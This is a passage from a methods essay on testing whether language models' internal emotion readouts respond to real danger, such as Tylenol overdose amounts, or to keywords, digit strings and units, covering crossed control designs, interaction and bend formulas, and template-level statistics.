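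The test needs enough templates to give a clear result even if a few fail. Suppose each template yields one verdict, such as whether the readout rises more across the limit than below it, and chance alone would give the expected verdict half the time. With six templates, five successes are too likely to occur by chance, so only a perfect score is convincing, with a chance probability of 1/64, or 1.6%. With 20 templates, five can fail for any reason and the result is still clear, because the probability of getting 15 or more successes by chance is 2.1%.

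The templates also have to differ in ways that could affect the model's response. Twenty sentences that all begin "I just took" are nearly one template. The experimenter can vary the user's mood, the position of the number, the reason for taking the drug, and whether the message ends with a question.

### Removing the keyword instead of holding it fixed

An experimenter can also remove a keyword instead of keeping it the same in both prompts. If a story about an angry man never uses "angry" or a synonym, a model that detects anger in it can't be relying on those words.

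Sofroniew and colleagues banned emotion words from the stories they used to make their vectors. Hollowell generated a new set of stories with the same prompt and read 300 of them. None used the word for its intended emotion, and that emotion was clear to Hollowell in 298. No one else read the stories, so we don't know whether others would agree.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) presents a larger collection made for this purpose. It contains 192 short vignettes that each convey one of eight emotions, such as rage, grief or admiration, through events alone. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote them without the emotion's name, its close synonyms, or phrases such as "lost his temper". Each vignette has a neutral version with the same characters and setting and about the same length. In one 82-word rage vignette, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund in six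 withdrawals. In the 81-word neutral version, the fund has grown and the records show six automatic deposits.

Keeman checked the vignettes with three tools:

- **A sentiment word list.** VADER, a program that scores text by its positive and negative words, still rated the emotional vignettes differently from the neutral ones. But none of the 441 strongly charged words that it found names an emotion. They include "hand", "clean", "death" and "died".
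- **An emotion word list.** The NRC Emotion Lexicon linked 6.0% of words in the emotional vignettes to an emotion, compared with 7.1% in the neutral ones.
- **A trained classifier.** A small language model that sorts text into seven emotion classes rated the emotional vignettes as more emotional on average, but it named the right emotion in only 5.2% of them. On ordinary texts that contain emotion words, it was right 82.5% of the time. Its score on the vignettes is below the 14.3% expected from guessing because it favored "disgust" for most of the emotions.

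*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) had earlier used 96 such vignettes to test six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Keeman trained probes on the models' activations and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen emotional text scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 1.000 on all six models. Probes that distinguished the eight emotions scored between 0.933 and 0.989, a drop of 1.1% to 6.6% from their scores on texts with emotion words. The drop was smallest in the larger models. Keeman concludes that models can detect that a text is emotional without keywords, but rely on them somewhat to identify which emotion it expresses.

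There is strong evidence against reliance on emotion words, but the probes could still rely on other vocabulary, because the paired texts differ in many words at once. One text has "withdrawal" and "zero balance" where the neutral text has "deposits" and a balance that has grown. A probe could learn that "died" and "withdrawal" are bad signs, much as the simple classifier of film reviews learned that "horror" was. The perfect scores appeared in early layers, between 9% and 38% of the way through the models, and responses to individual words are also strongest in early layers.

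Keeman tested one alternative explanation, that the probe was detecting vivid writing. The probe gave 24 richly detailed but unemotional narratives an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. This makes vividness an unlikely explanation, but the probe could still have been detecting words such as "died". A more direct check for this would be to train a word-count classifier on the vignettes. Ready-made word lists are a weaker check because they can miss cues specific to these vignettes, including their only author's writing habits.

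A dose pair leaves much less room for dispute because the number is the only possible cue. Its disadvantage is that emotions such as grief and admiration have no standard unit. AIPsy-Affect includes 48 vignettes of moderate intensity, but Keeman had to judge how intense each one was, whereas anyone can verify that 3,000 is less than 5,000. The strategies can also be combined. The Tylenol templates already leave out "overdose" and "poison", so a model has to infer the danger from an amount.

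The layout of AIPsy-Affect is also useful for dose tests. Keeman set every emotion in six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal and medical failure, and wrote four vignettes for each combination. A probe that detects financial betrayal would respond to it in the vignettes for all eight emotions, so it couldn't be mistaken for a detector of rage. Similarly, each template in a dose test has to appear with every dose. If every dangerous dose appeared in a worried message and every safe one in a cheerful message, a model could respond to the mood alone.

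The earlier collection also had too few texts for one of its analyses. It too had four vignettes per combination, but only three kinds of situation. The analysis compared how similar the activations were for different groups of vignettes. It could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.009 in cosine similarity, but the actual differences were between 0.001 and 0.005. An experimenter can estimate the smallest detectable difference from a small pilot before writing the full set.

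### Asking experts whether the meaning changed

The person who edits a prompt can misjudge whether the edit changes its meaning. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in an invariance test of medical advice. GPT-4o rewrote descriptions of patients in four ways: switching the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more dramatic, or making it more hesitant. Physicians and five language models then answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Three physicians judged each version, and none saw two versions of the same case.

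The researchers used a list of terms to exclude cases where gender mattered medically, such as pregnancies, before changing the gender in the others. Even so, the physicians' majority verdict differed between the original and the rewrite in 9.6% to 23.0% of the gender comparisons, and in 9.4% to 26.5% of the tone comparisons. The researchers repeated their analysis without the cases where the verdict differed.

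The filter discards some good rewrites along with the bad ones, because different physicians may disagree about the same text. If each physician independently reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, which is close to their measured accuracy, a majority of three is wrong in 2.8% of cases. Two such panels would disagree about 5% of the time on identical text, and more often if the difficult judgments were concentrated in a few cases. The filter therefore leaves fewer cases, but those that remain are more trustworthy.

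On the cases that remained, accuracy averaged over the rewrites and questions fell by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Much stronger models have since overtaken all three. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this comparison favors them because the filter kept only cases where their majority was stable. Still, the models changed their answers where the physicians, as a group, saw no reason to.

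In one case, a patient with stomach pain blamed a spicy lunch, and all five models answered that no test or referral was needed. After GPT-4o added hedges such as "might" and "possibly", all five recommended one. The physicians gave the same verdict for both versions.

Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict doesn't prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. When one rewrite changed "difficulty swallowing" to "some difficulty swallowing", four of the five models stopped recommending a visit. The physicians still wanted to see the patient, so the models were wrong by that standard. But "some" arguably makes the problem sound milder, so the models may have responded to a real difference in meaning but given it too much weight.

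A dose test needs the reverse of this filter, keeping only the templates where the experts' verdict changes with the dose. The label shows whether an amount exceeds a limit, but not how a good reply should differ, so experts have to judge that. Several clinicians each read one version of a message and say whether it calls for reassurance or urgent advice, or that they can't tell. A template passes if the majority chooses reassurance at 1,000 and 3,000 mg and urgent advice at 5,000 and 7,000 mg. If many clinicians ask about earlier doses, the wording needs revising.

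Clear rules make such judgments more consistent but don't remove disagreement. Kousar and colleagues' two annotators worked from a shared guide and the official labels but still disagreed on 8 of the 230 questions. The experimenter should finish this filtering before running the model, because an experimenter who has seen the results will be tempted to find fault with the templates the model failed on.

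## How models can misread numbers and units

Clinicians may agree that 7,000 mg of Tylenol calls for a different reply from 1,000 mg, but the two messages differ in their digits as well as in their danger. A model can react to the digits without working out how much medicine they describe. If a message contains "8000 mg", the reaction could depend on any of these:

- The digit string. As a piece of text, 8000 is closer to 800 than to 7999. Deleting one zero gives 800, but getting to 7999 means replacing all four digits.
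- The digit count. 8000 has four digits, like 1000 and unlike 500.
- The numeral without its unit. 8000 mg and 8000 micrograms share a numeral, though 8000 micrograms is only 8 mg.
- The combined amount. 8000 mg and 8 grams are the same quantity.

Only a reaction to the combined amount is a reaction to the dose.

### Numbers as strings of digits

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, which took a million questions per model. They then tried to predict the ratings from two measures of distance between the numbers. Edit distance is the fewest digit insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one number into the other, so 100 and 200 are one edit apart. Logarithmic distance depends on the ratio between the numbers,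 so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200.

On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, and edit distance alone explained 21%. Together they explained 73%, about 12 percentage points more than logarithmic distance alone.

This may not be a mistake, because "similar" can mean "similar-looking". Marjieh and colleagues tried to settle the ambiguity by labeling the numbers the way programmers do, as integers or strings of text. The unique contribution of edit distance fell to about 8 points with the integer label and rose to about 21 with the string label. Context changes how much the digits matter, but even an explicit integer label didn't eliminate their effect.

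In their last experiment, Marjieh and colleagues tested models on thousands of questions that had a right answer. In one, a user needs a compound at about 785 parts per million and has two test tubes, one at 685 and one at 791. The 791 tube is the right choice because it is only 6 units away, but the 685 tube, 100 units away, looks more like 785 because it differs in one digit rather than two. With three-digit numbers, Llama 3.1 8B chose the look-alike 36.86% of the time, the 70-billion-parameter version 11.38%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47.03%, 19.04% and 0.41%.

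The highest rates are hard to interpret. The model chooses between only two tubes, so every wrong answer counts as a string error, and random guessing would produce a string-error rate of 50%. Llama's 47% on long numbers could therefore come from guessing. Its 37% on short numbers has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test-tube choice on the leading models of 2026. GPT-4o, from 2024, chose wrongly only about once in 5,000 short questions, so current large models would probably get nearly all of them right. But digits can still affect how models compare numbers. *The Other Mind* (2025) collected similarity ratings from 12 models and found that logarithmic distance predicted most of them best, but edit distance became a better predictor when the same numbers were presented as years. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) examined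 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. In 19 of them, the similarity between two numbers followed the digit strings more closely than the values. Embedding models are not chatbots, but these results show that the problem persists in newer systems.

### The jump at an extra digit

People often find two speech sounds easier to tell apart when they belong to different categories, such as "b" and "p". Psychologists call this categorical perception. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for a similar effect in language models between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a digit.

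Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into templates called carrier sentences, such as "Approximately {N} cases were observed". For each number, Cacioli averaged the activations over four sentences and then measured the distance between the averages for every pair of numbers. The experiment compared two predictions of these distances:

smooth: distance = |log a − log b|

with a jump: distance = |log a − log b| + 1 if a and b have different digit counts

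The six models had 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. In all six, the prediction with a jump fit better at every layer in the main analysis. Its rank correlation with the measured distances was higher by 0.023 to 0.087. For numbers from 70 to 130, which gain a third digit at 100, the improvement was 0.162 to 0.476. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighboring numbers.

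Adding a jump anywhere could improve the fit, so Cacioli tested jumps at 15 and 150, where the digit count doesn't change. The jump at 15 made the fit worse in all six models, and the jump at 150 improved it by at most 0.042.

The temperature control instead used a boundary in meaning. Its sentences gave temperatures from −20 to 100°C, with the jump placed at about 22°C, roughly where "cold" gives way to "hot". This jump made the fit worse in every model. Cacioli acknowledges that the boundary between hot and cold is fuzzy. The temperatures also vary from one to three digits and some have minus signs, which could hide a small effect at 22°C.

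Another control replaced the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". Without any information about their order, the words produced essentially no jump. When the prompt first listed them in order, there was a small jump, with improvements of 0.004 to 0.017. This was about half the effect at 10 in the two instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, and an eighth or less in the other four. Digits can't explain this part of the effect, because the invented words have none. But in most of the models, most of the effect seems to come from how numbers are written.

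The Llama tokenizer stores 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each, yet the Llama models' jump at 100 was among the largest in the study. Matching token counts in a dose test is therefore no substitute for matching digit counts.

The jump hardly affected the models' answers. Four of the six were right at least 99.9% of the time when asked which of two numbers was larger, and the other two were at chance. Most models were slightly more confident when the numbers had different digit counts. In one Llama model, Cacioli pushed the activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the model's confidence noticeably at an early layer but very little at the middle layers, where the jump was clearest. A digit-count effect can therefore be easy to measure in activations that have little influence on the answer.

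### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Models compare numbers less accurately when the numbers are written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly but had trouble with questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. GPT-4.1 got 94% of these right, and seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got 50% to 70%, where 50% is chance. Simple classifiers trained on the open models' activations picked the larger number 93% to 99% of the time, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has failed to represent the amounts. Yuchi and colleagues didn't test units, which add a step because the model has to combine each number with the size of its unit.

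Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied that step in seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" and measured how close the two amounts were with a logarithmic margin:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units relative to a common unit. A positive margin means that the first amount is larger, and a negative one means that the second is. With base-10 logarithms and meters as the common unit, the example gives

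log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models did well when one amount was much larger than the other and worse as the margin approached zero. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Each range covers positive and negative margins:

| Size of margin | Ratio of larger to smaller amount | Accuracy when writing out the amount | Accuracy when choosing A or B |
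|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | up to 1.6 | 75–79% | 79–82% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 87–88% | 91–93% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3.2 to 10 | 92–93% | 97–99% |
| 1 to 2 | 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |

A model that converted both amounts to meters imprecisely would also have trouble with close pairs. Sasaki and colleagues considered another explanation, in which the model compares the numbers and the units separately and adds up the results. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number cue favors the first amount because 110 is larger than 1.2, and the unit cue favors the second because a meter is longer than a centimeter. For 5 m and 3 cm, both cues favor the first. The cues always conflict when close amounts are in different units, and this method would make mistakes when they conflict.

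To compare the explanations, the researchers used regression to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer, measured by the difference between the two answers' average token log-probabilities. One regression used only the true margin, and another used only the directions of the two cues (which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit). For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the true margin explained 0.690 of the variance across all questions and the cues explained 0.817. Near the boundary, where the margin was at most 0.2 in either direction, the true margin explained 0.022 and the cues 0.763. On metric masses, which included milligrams and grams, the figures near the boundary were 0.016 and 0.723.

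This contrast is smaller than it looks because these regressions fit straight lines. A model that converted units perfectly might switch abruptly from one answer to the other at a margin of zero, which a straight line would fit badly. When Sasaki and colleagues used small neural networks, which can fit a sudden switch, the margin's share near the boundary rose to 0.356. A network given the exact number difference and unit difference reached 0.736. These two differences add up to the margin, so that network had all the information in the margin too. Its higher result shows that the model's preferences depended on something besides the true difference in amount, though the model may also have used that difference.

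The number cue also seems to reflect the number's value rather than its appearance. When the first digit, the digit count or both replaced the number cue, they and the unit cue together explained at most 18.6% of the variance near the boundary.

The researchers then tested whether the models use these differences. They trained a method to find two parts of a model's activations, one for the difference between the numbers and one for the difference between the units. They replaced each part with the corresponding part from another question and checked whether the answer changed as the new differences implied. In a version with carefully matched questions, Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer 89.1% of the time, averaged over three layers (chance was 50%). When they instead replaced parts that represented the two complete amounts on a common scale, the rate was 80.8%. Replacing randomly chosen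 parts gave results near chance.

This is good evidence that the number and unit differences influence the answer. A model can keep them separate and still be right, as the margin formula always is. Errors arise when a model gives the differences the wrong weights or registers only their directions. The 80.8% is also well above chance, and Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact conversion and rough cues may coexist in one model.

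These results describe models that answer immediately. A version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. A dose test that allows reasoning before the answer may therefore miss a weakness that appears when the model has to reply at once.

### Missing units in medical records

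In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 1,624 questions about hospital patients' vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure. They presented the same measurements as structured records, as sentences in one fixed pattern, and in wording adapted from real clinical notes. OpenAI's GPT-5 found single values almost perfectly in every format. But when it counted the records that met a condition, such as an abnormally fast heart rate, its accuracy was 79.6% with the fixed sentences and 62.2% with the clinical wording.

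Misread numbers may account for only part of the drop. The clinical version was more than twice as long, and a manual check of 100 of its samples found errors in 4. One faulty record can change the answer to a counting question.

A more controlled experiment tested 14 of the models on the 201 counting questions, starting from the fixed sentences and changing one feature at a time. Removing the units lowered average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, about three questions. Abbreviating the field labels, for example from "heart rate" to "HR", lowered it by 3.5 points, and doing both lowered it by 4.8. With both changes, Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini fell from 59.7% to 44.8%, while GPT-4.1-mini fell from 82.1% to 79.2%. One small medical model improved by 6 points, so differences of a few points in a single model may be noise.

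Removing units lowered performance only slightly, possibly because the models could work out the missing unit from the label and the value. A blood pressure of 120/70 is in mmHg even if the note omits the unit, and a temperature of 37 is evidently in Celsius. The result therefore doesn't show that models ignore units. Changing a unit is a stronger test than deleting it because it also changes the amount.

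### Consequences for a series of doses

String similarity is unlikely to produce a false dose-response curve if the experimenter uses round four-digit doses. The doses 1000, 3000, 5000 and 7000 are all one character edit apart, so string similarity alone would not put them in order. If a model responded to both string similarity and value, the curve would be flatter or less regular. Including 500 in the series creates another problem, because 500 is one edit away from 5000.

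Keeping to four digits also avoids any jump at 1,000. Cacioli tested only the boundaries at 10 and 100, so the size of that jump is unknown. A greater distance between activations also doesn't determine which way a readout will move, so the extra digit could raise the "afraid" reading, lower it or leave it unchanged.

If every prompt in a series gives the dose in milligrams, the series can't show whether the model uses the unit, because the numbers alone put the doses in the right order. The test also needs control prompts that change the unit.

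Unit comparisons could also matter near the safety limit, even though the prompt never mentions the limit. A model that has learned the limit as "4 grams" has to compare grams with the milligrams in the message. The margin from 4 g is only 0.10 for 5,000 mg and −0.12 for 3,000 mg, both in the range where Qwen3-4B-Base got more than a fifth of its length comparisons wrong. A small model's curve might therefore be less sharp around the limit even if the model isn't matching keywords. The experimenter can check for this by asking the same model whether 5,000 mg is more than 4 g.

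These concerns apply more to Hong's replication than to the original experiment. Hong's model, Llama 3.1 8B, made the most string errors in the test-tube experiment, and Cacioli found the digit-count jump in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The evidence on digit-count jumps and unit cues comes only from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none of these studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Larger models make far fewer mistakes when comparing numbers, but researchers can't tell from their answers whether digit strings or digit counts still affect the activations used to measure "afraid".

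## Controls that separate danger from the size of the number

A crossed design can separate danger from the size of the number, which testing more Tylenol doses can't do because the two always rise together. It varies two or more elements of the prompt in every combination, such as two amounts (1000 and 8000) and two things to count (milligrams of Tylenol and steps walked). Of the four resulting prompts, only the one with 8000 milligrams of Tylenol describes a danger.

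There are at least five possible explanations for a high reading at 8000 mg:

- Drug name: the model reacts to "Tylenol" with the same alarm at every dose.
- Larger number: the alarm grows with the number, whatever it counts.
- Digit string: the model reacts to the characters 8000 wherever they appear.
- Memorised phrase: the training text contained "8000 mg of Tylenol" next to warnings, and the model repeats the alarm without working out the amount.
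- Danger: the model combines the number, unit and substance and compares the result with what is safe.

Each row of the table changes one prompt into another and shows how the reading should move under each explanation.

| Change to the prompt | Drug name | Larger number | Digit string | Memorised phrase | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 → 8000 mg of Tylenol | same | up | up | up | up |
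| 1000 → 8000 steps | same | up | up | same | same |
| 2 → 8 hours since the last dose | same | up | same | same | down |
| 8000 mg → 8 g of Tylenol | same | down | down | down | same |
| 8000 mg → 8000 micrograms of Tylenol | same | same | same | down | down |
| 2 → 16 tablets of 500 mg | same | up | same | same | up |
| Invented drug, 5000 mg taken, stated limit 2000 → 9000 mg | same | up | same | same | down |

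The hours row and the invented-drug row each separate danger from all four rival explanations, because only danger predicts a fall in those rows. When a model fails those two tests, the other rows help to identify which rival explains its behavior.

### What each control rules out

The simplest control varies a step count instead of a Tylenol dose. Walking 8,000 steps in a day is ordinary, so a readout that rises as much for steps as for Tylenol is tracking the number or its digits. But a readout that stays flat for steps doesn't rule out a memorised phrase about Tylenol, because few texts warn about walking 8,000 steps.

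A quantity where more means safer is a stricter test, because the model's response should fall as the number rises if it tracks danger, and rise if it tracks the size of the number. Time since the last dose is one example. The label rules that Kousar and colleagues used allow 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol every six hours, so a user who takes a second 1,000 mg dose two hours after the first is too early, but eight hours after is fine. Taking one dose early is a small risk, so the expected fall is also small. Comparing a diver who has 10 minutes of air left with one who has 80 gives a larger contrast.

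Changing the unit can hold either the dose or the number fixed. Compared with 8000 mg, the reading should stay the same at 8 g, which is the same dose, and fall at 8000 micrograms, which is a trivial amount. The microgram version also tests whether the model reacts to large numbers only when they count medicine, an explanation that a prompt counting steps can't exclude. Small models make mistakes with units, so a failure here doesn't prove keyword matching.

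The tablet and invented-drug controls are meant to keep a model from passing by recalling memorised text. A model has probably seen warnings about 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and perhaps about 8 g as well, so it could pass the unit control by remembering both. "16 tablets of 500 mg" is the same dose, but the prompt doesn't state the total, so the model has to multiply. It may have seen warnings about 16 tablets too, so it's better to test every combination of two tablet counts and two strengths. Six or twelve tablets of 160 mg (a children's strength) or 500 mg give daily totals of 960, 1,920, 3,000 and 6,000 mg. Only twelve tablets of 500 mg exceed the limit, and both "twelve tablets" and "500 mg" also appear in safe prompts.

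An invented drug is a stricter control because no training text can contain warnings about it. The prompt has to state the limit. In one version, adults shouldn't take more than 2000 mg a day and the user has taken 5000 mg. In the other, the limit is 9000 mg, so the same dose is safe even though the prompt contains a larger number. This control requires less medical knowledge than the Tylenol prompt, since the model only has to compare two numbers in the prompt. It tests whether the reading changes with the result of that comparison.

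The invented name shouldn't resemble a real one. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) made two fake versions of each of 653 real drug names. One kept the real ending, as in "dimicillin", and the other was entirely invented, as in "dimiglimto". Across ten models, answers were more likely to treat a name as a medicine of the matching class if it had a real ending. Models even tended to accept "tablecillin" as a drug. Of 70 examined answers that treated a fictitious drug as real, 79% contained claims traceable to real drugs. A model's answer about an invented drug ending in "-cillin" could therefore draw on penicillin's safety record.

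Borrowing a name from a novel or a game isn't safe either. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses fictional drugs and notes that many fictional entities have probably appeared in training text. The experimenter should invent both halves of the name and search for it before using it.

### The interaction formula

The comparison between Tylenol and steps reduces to one number, called the interaction:

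interaction = (drug high − drug low) − (control high − control low)

Suppose the "afraid" readout goes from 0.20 to 0.70 as the Tylenol dose rises and from 0.10 to 0.25 as the step count rises. These numbers are invented. The interaction is

(0.70 − 0.20) − (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35

A larger number raises the reading by 0.15 even when it is a count of steps, so the other 0.35 of the Tylenol rise needs a different explanation. The difference between 0.20 and 0.10 at the low amounts doesn't affect this comparison, because anything the word "Tylenol" adds at both doses cancels out when the low-dose reading is subtracted from the high-dose reading.

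The next table, also with invented readings, shows why the interaction is more informative than the Tylenol curve. A model that reacts separately to the drug's name and to the number has its highest reading on the overdose, as does a model that recognizes danger, but the first model's interaction is zero.

| Explanation | Tylenol 1000 | Tylenol 8000 | Steps 1000 | Steps 8000 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
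| Drug name | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Larger number | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Name and number, added | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Danger | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A memorised phrase would produce the same row as danger, which is why the tablets and the invented drug are still necessary.

Mo and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to drug names, combining a real or invented stem with a real or invented ending. They divided the difference between the real name and the fully invented one into shares for the stem, the ending and their interaction. The shares add up to 1, so one can exceed 1 if another is negative. For the sleeping pill zolpidem, the interaction's share was 1.22 in a 7-billion-parameter model called OLMo 3, so the model was responding to the whole name, and it described the drug correctly. For the antihistamine antazoline, the ending's share was 2.27 and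 the interaction's was −1.52, and the model confused the drug with naphazoline, which has the same ending.

The experimenter has to test the interaction, which is the difference between the Tylenol rise and the step rise, instead of testing each curve separately. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) explains that when two effects are nearly identical, one can be significant and the other not, just because its data happen to be noisier. A significant Tylenol rise and a nonsignificant step rise therefore don't show that the readout responds only to Tylenol.

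The interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose the readout is the probability of a warning, and it rises from 0.90 to 0.99 for Tylenol and from 0.10 to 0.50 for steps. In probabilities, the interaction is 0.09 − 0.40 = −0.31, but the Tylenol probability could have risen by at most 0.10. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the rises are 2.40 and 2.20, so the interaction is +0.20. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results and be wary of any interaction whose sign depends on that choice.

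The tablet design has a similar complication. The interaction is zero if the readout adds separate responses to the number of tablets and their strength, and positive if the readout is proportional to the total dose. But it is also zero if the readout is proportional to the logarithm of the total dose, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A positive interaction is therefore informative, but a zero doesn't prove that the model failed to multiply.

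### Testing for a bend at the safety limit

A positive interaction shows that the number matters more for the drug than for the control, but not that the model treats the safety limit as special. The readout might rise steadily with milligrams of any medicine, even at safe doses. To check, the experimenter looks at whether the curve changes shape near the safety limit.

Take daily totals of 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 mg, and call the readings r₁, r₃, r₅ and r₇. The limit lies in the middle gap. Two quantities describe what happens there:

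jump = (r₅ − r₃) − ½[(r₃ − r₁) + (r₇ − r₅)]

bend = (r₇ − r₅) − (r₃ − r₁)

The jump compares the rise across the limit with the average rise on either side. The bend compares the slope above the limit with the slope below it. The readings below are invented to show typical shapes:

| Shape of the curve | r₁ | r₃ | r₅ | r₇ | Jump | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
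| Logarithm of the dose | 0 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.95 | −0.21 | −0.76 |
| Alarm off, then on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat up to 4,000 mg, then rising | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Square of the dose | 1 | 9 | 25 | 49 | 0 | 16 |

A positive jump or a positive bend is evidence against both a steady rise and a logarithmic one, which is the most likely shape for a model that tracks numbers. But the last row has a large bend and no special point, because a curve that steepens throughout has a positive bend wherever the experimenter measures it.

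Decoy limits solve this problem, though they need more doses, with at least three on each side of every limit tested. The experimenter fits

readout = a + b × dose + c × max(0, dose − L)

where L is the limit and c is the change in slope there. The fit is then repeated with L at places where nothing medical happens, such as 2,500 or 6,500 mg. If the model responds to the real limit, the curve should fit best with L near it. Cacioli's tests at 15 and 150 were decoys of this kind. Cacioli also fixed the size of the jump in advance instead of fitting it to the data, so the better fit at 10 and 100 couldn't come from an extra adjustable number.

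The real dose limit should be far from any change in digit count. Ibuprofen is awkward to test because the Advil label that Kousar and colleagues used allows 1,200 mg in 24 hours, just above the point where the number gains a fourth digit. A bend in the model's responses there could come from the danger or from the extra digit. Tylenol's limit is far from both 1,000 and 10,000, but it is not well defined, since the labels and the general maximum range from 3,000 to 4,000 mg.

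Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked for this kind of jump by asking 44 open models yes-or-no questions about whether using a tool was wise in a given situation. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, and an industrial dehumidifier does the reverse. Crossing the two tools with the two room states changes the right answer without changing the knowledge needed to reach it. A fixed rule scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brought the room to normal, and "yes" was correct only if the score was above zero.

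The rate of yes answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. The jump was significant in 19 of the 21 models with the most reliable fits. A model that weighed the size of the benefit would say yes more and more often as the score rose, but no model said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A simple jump predicted held-out answers as well as a smooth S-shaped curve did.

The jump was also one point lower than the rule implied, because models accepted actions that left the room no better off. All the questions with a score of 0 involved a tool that slightly overshot, so the data can't show whether the models or the rule put the boundary in the wrong place. A dose test could have the same problem. If the curve turned at 3,000 mg instead of 4,000, the model might be mistaken, or it might be using the stricter label.

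The experimenter sets the invented drug's limit, so there is no argument over where it is. One set of prompts can give a limit of 3,500 mg and another 6,500 mg, with the same doses in both. If the bend moves with the stated limit, neither a digit effect nor a curve that is the same in every prompt can explain it. The experimenter should also use the two limits in prompts about a harmless quantity, such as a step target, to check that the digits of the limit aren't changing the reading.

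### Why templates are the unit of analysis

A crossed design with twenty templates, nine doses and four quantities produces 720 prompts, but they aren't 720 independent pieces of evidence.

The correction for this is the one that shrank Hong's 24 trends. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives it in general form. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between results from the same template, n prompts are worth

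n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even a weak correlation is costly. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, 500 prompts are worth about 147.

Treating questions built from the same template as independent can make weak results look reliable. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) tested a small model after each round of training on 889 questions that came from only 25 templates. When the analysis accounted for the templates, the gains from the first two rounds held up in all four training runs, but the third round's gain was clearly above zero in only one.

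The simplest safe method for a dose test is to calculate one interaction per template and analyze those values. For example, if 20 templates give an average interaction of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.40 (invented values), the standard error is 0.40/√20 ≈ 0.09, and the 95% interval is about 0.11 to 0.49. Adding doses makes each template's estimate more precise, but testing whether the effect holds for other wordings requires more templates.

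This method requires every template to work with both the drug and the control, so that each interaction compares the two in the same template. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends such paired differences whenever the same items appear in several conditions, because pairing cancels out differences in difficulty between items.

A mixed-effects regression serves the same purpose in more complicated designs. It estimates the average effect while letting each template have its own starting level. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether models share human illusions about time, built 6,684 pairs of scenarios from 115 templates and used this kind of regression to compare people with language models. For a dose test, the regression should also let the size of the dose effect vary between templates. Otherwise it can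 overstate the certainty of an effect that appears in only some of them.

### A repeat on three open models with a step count

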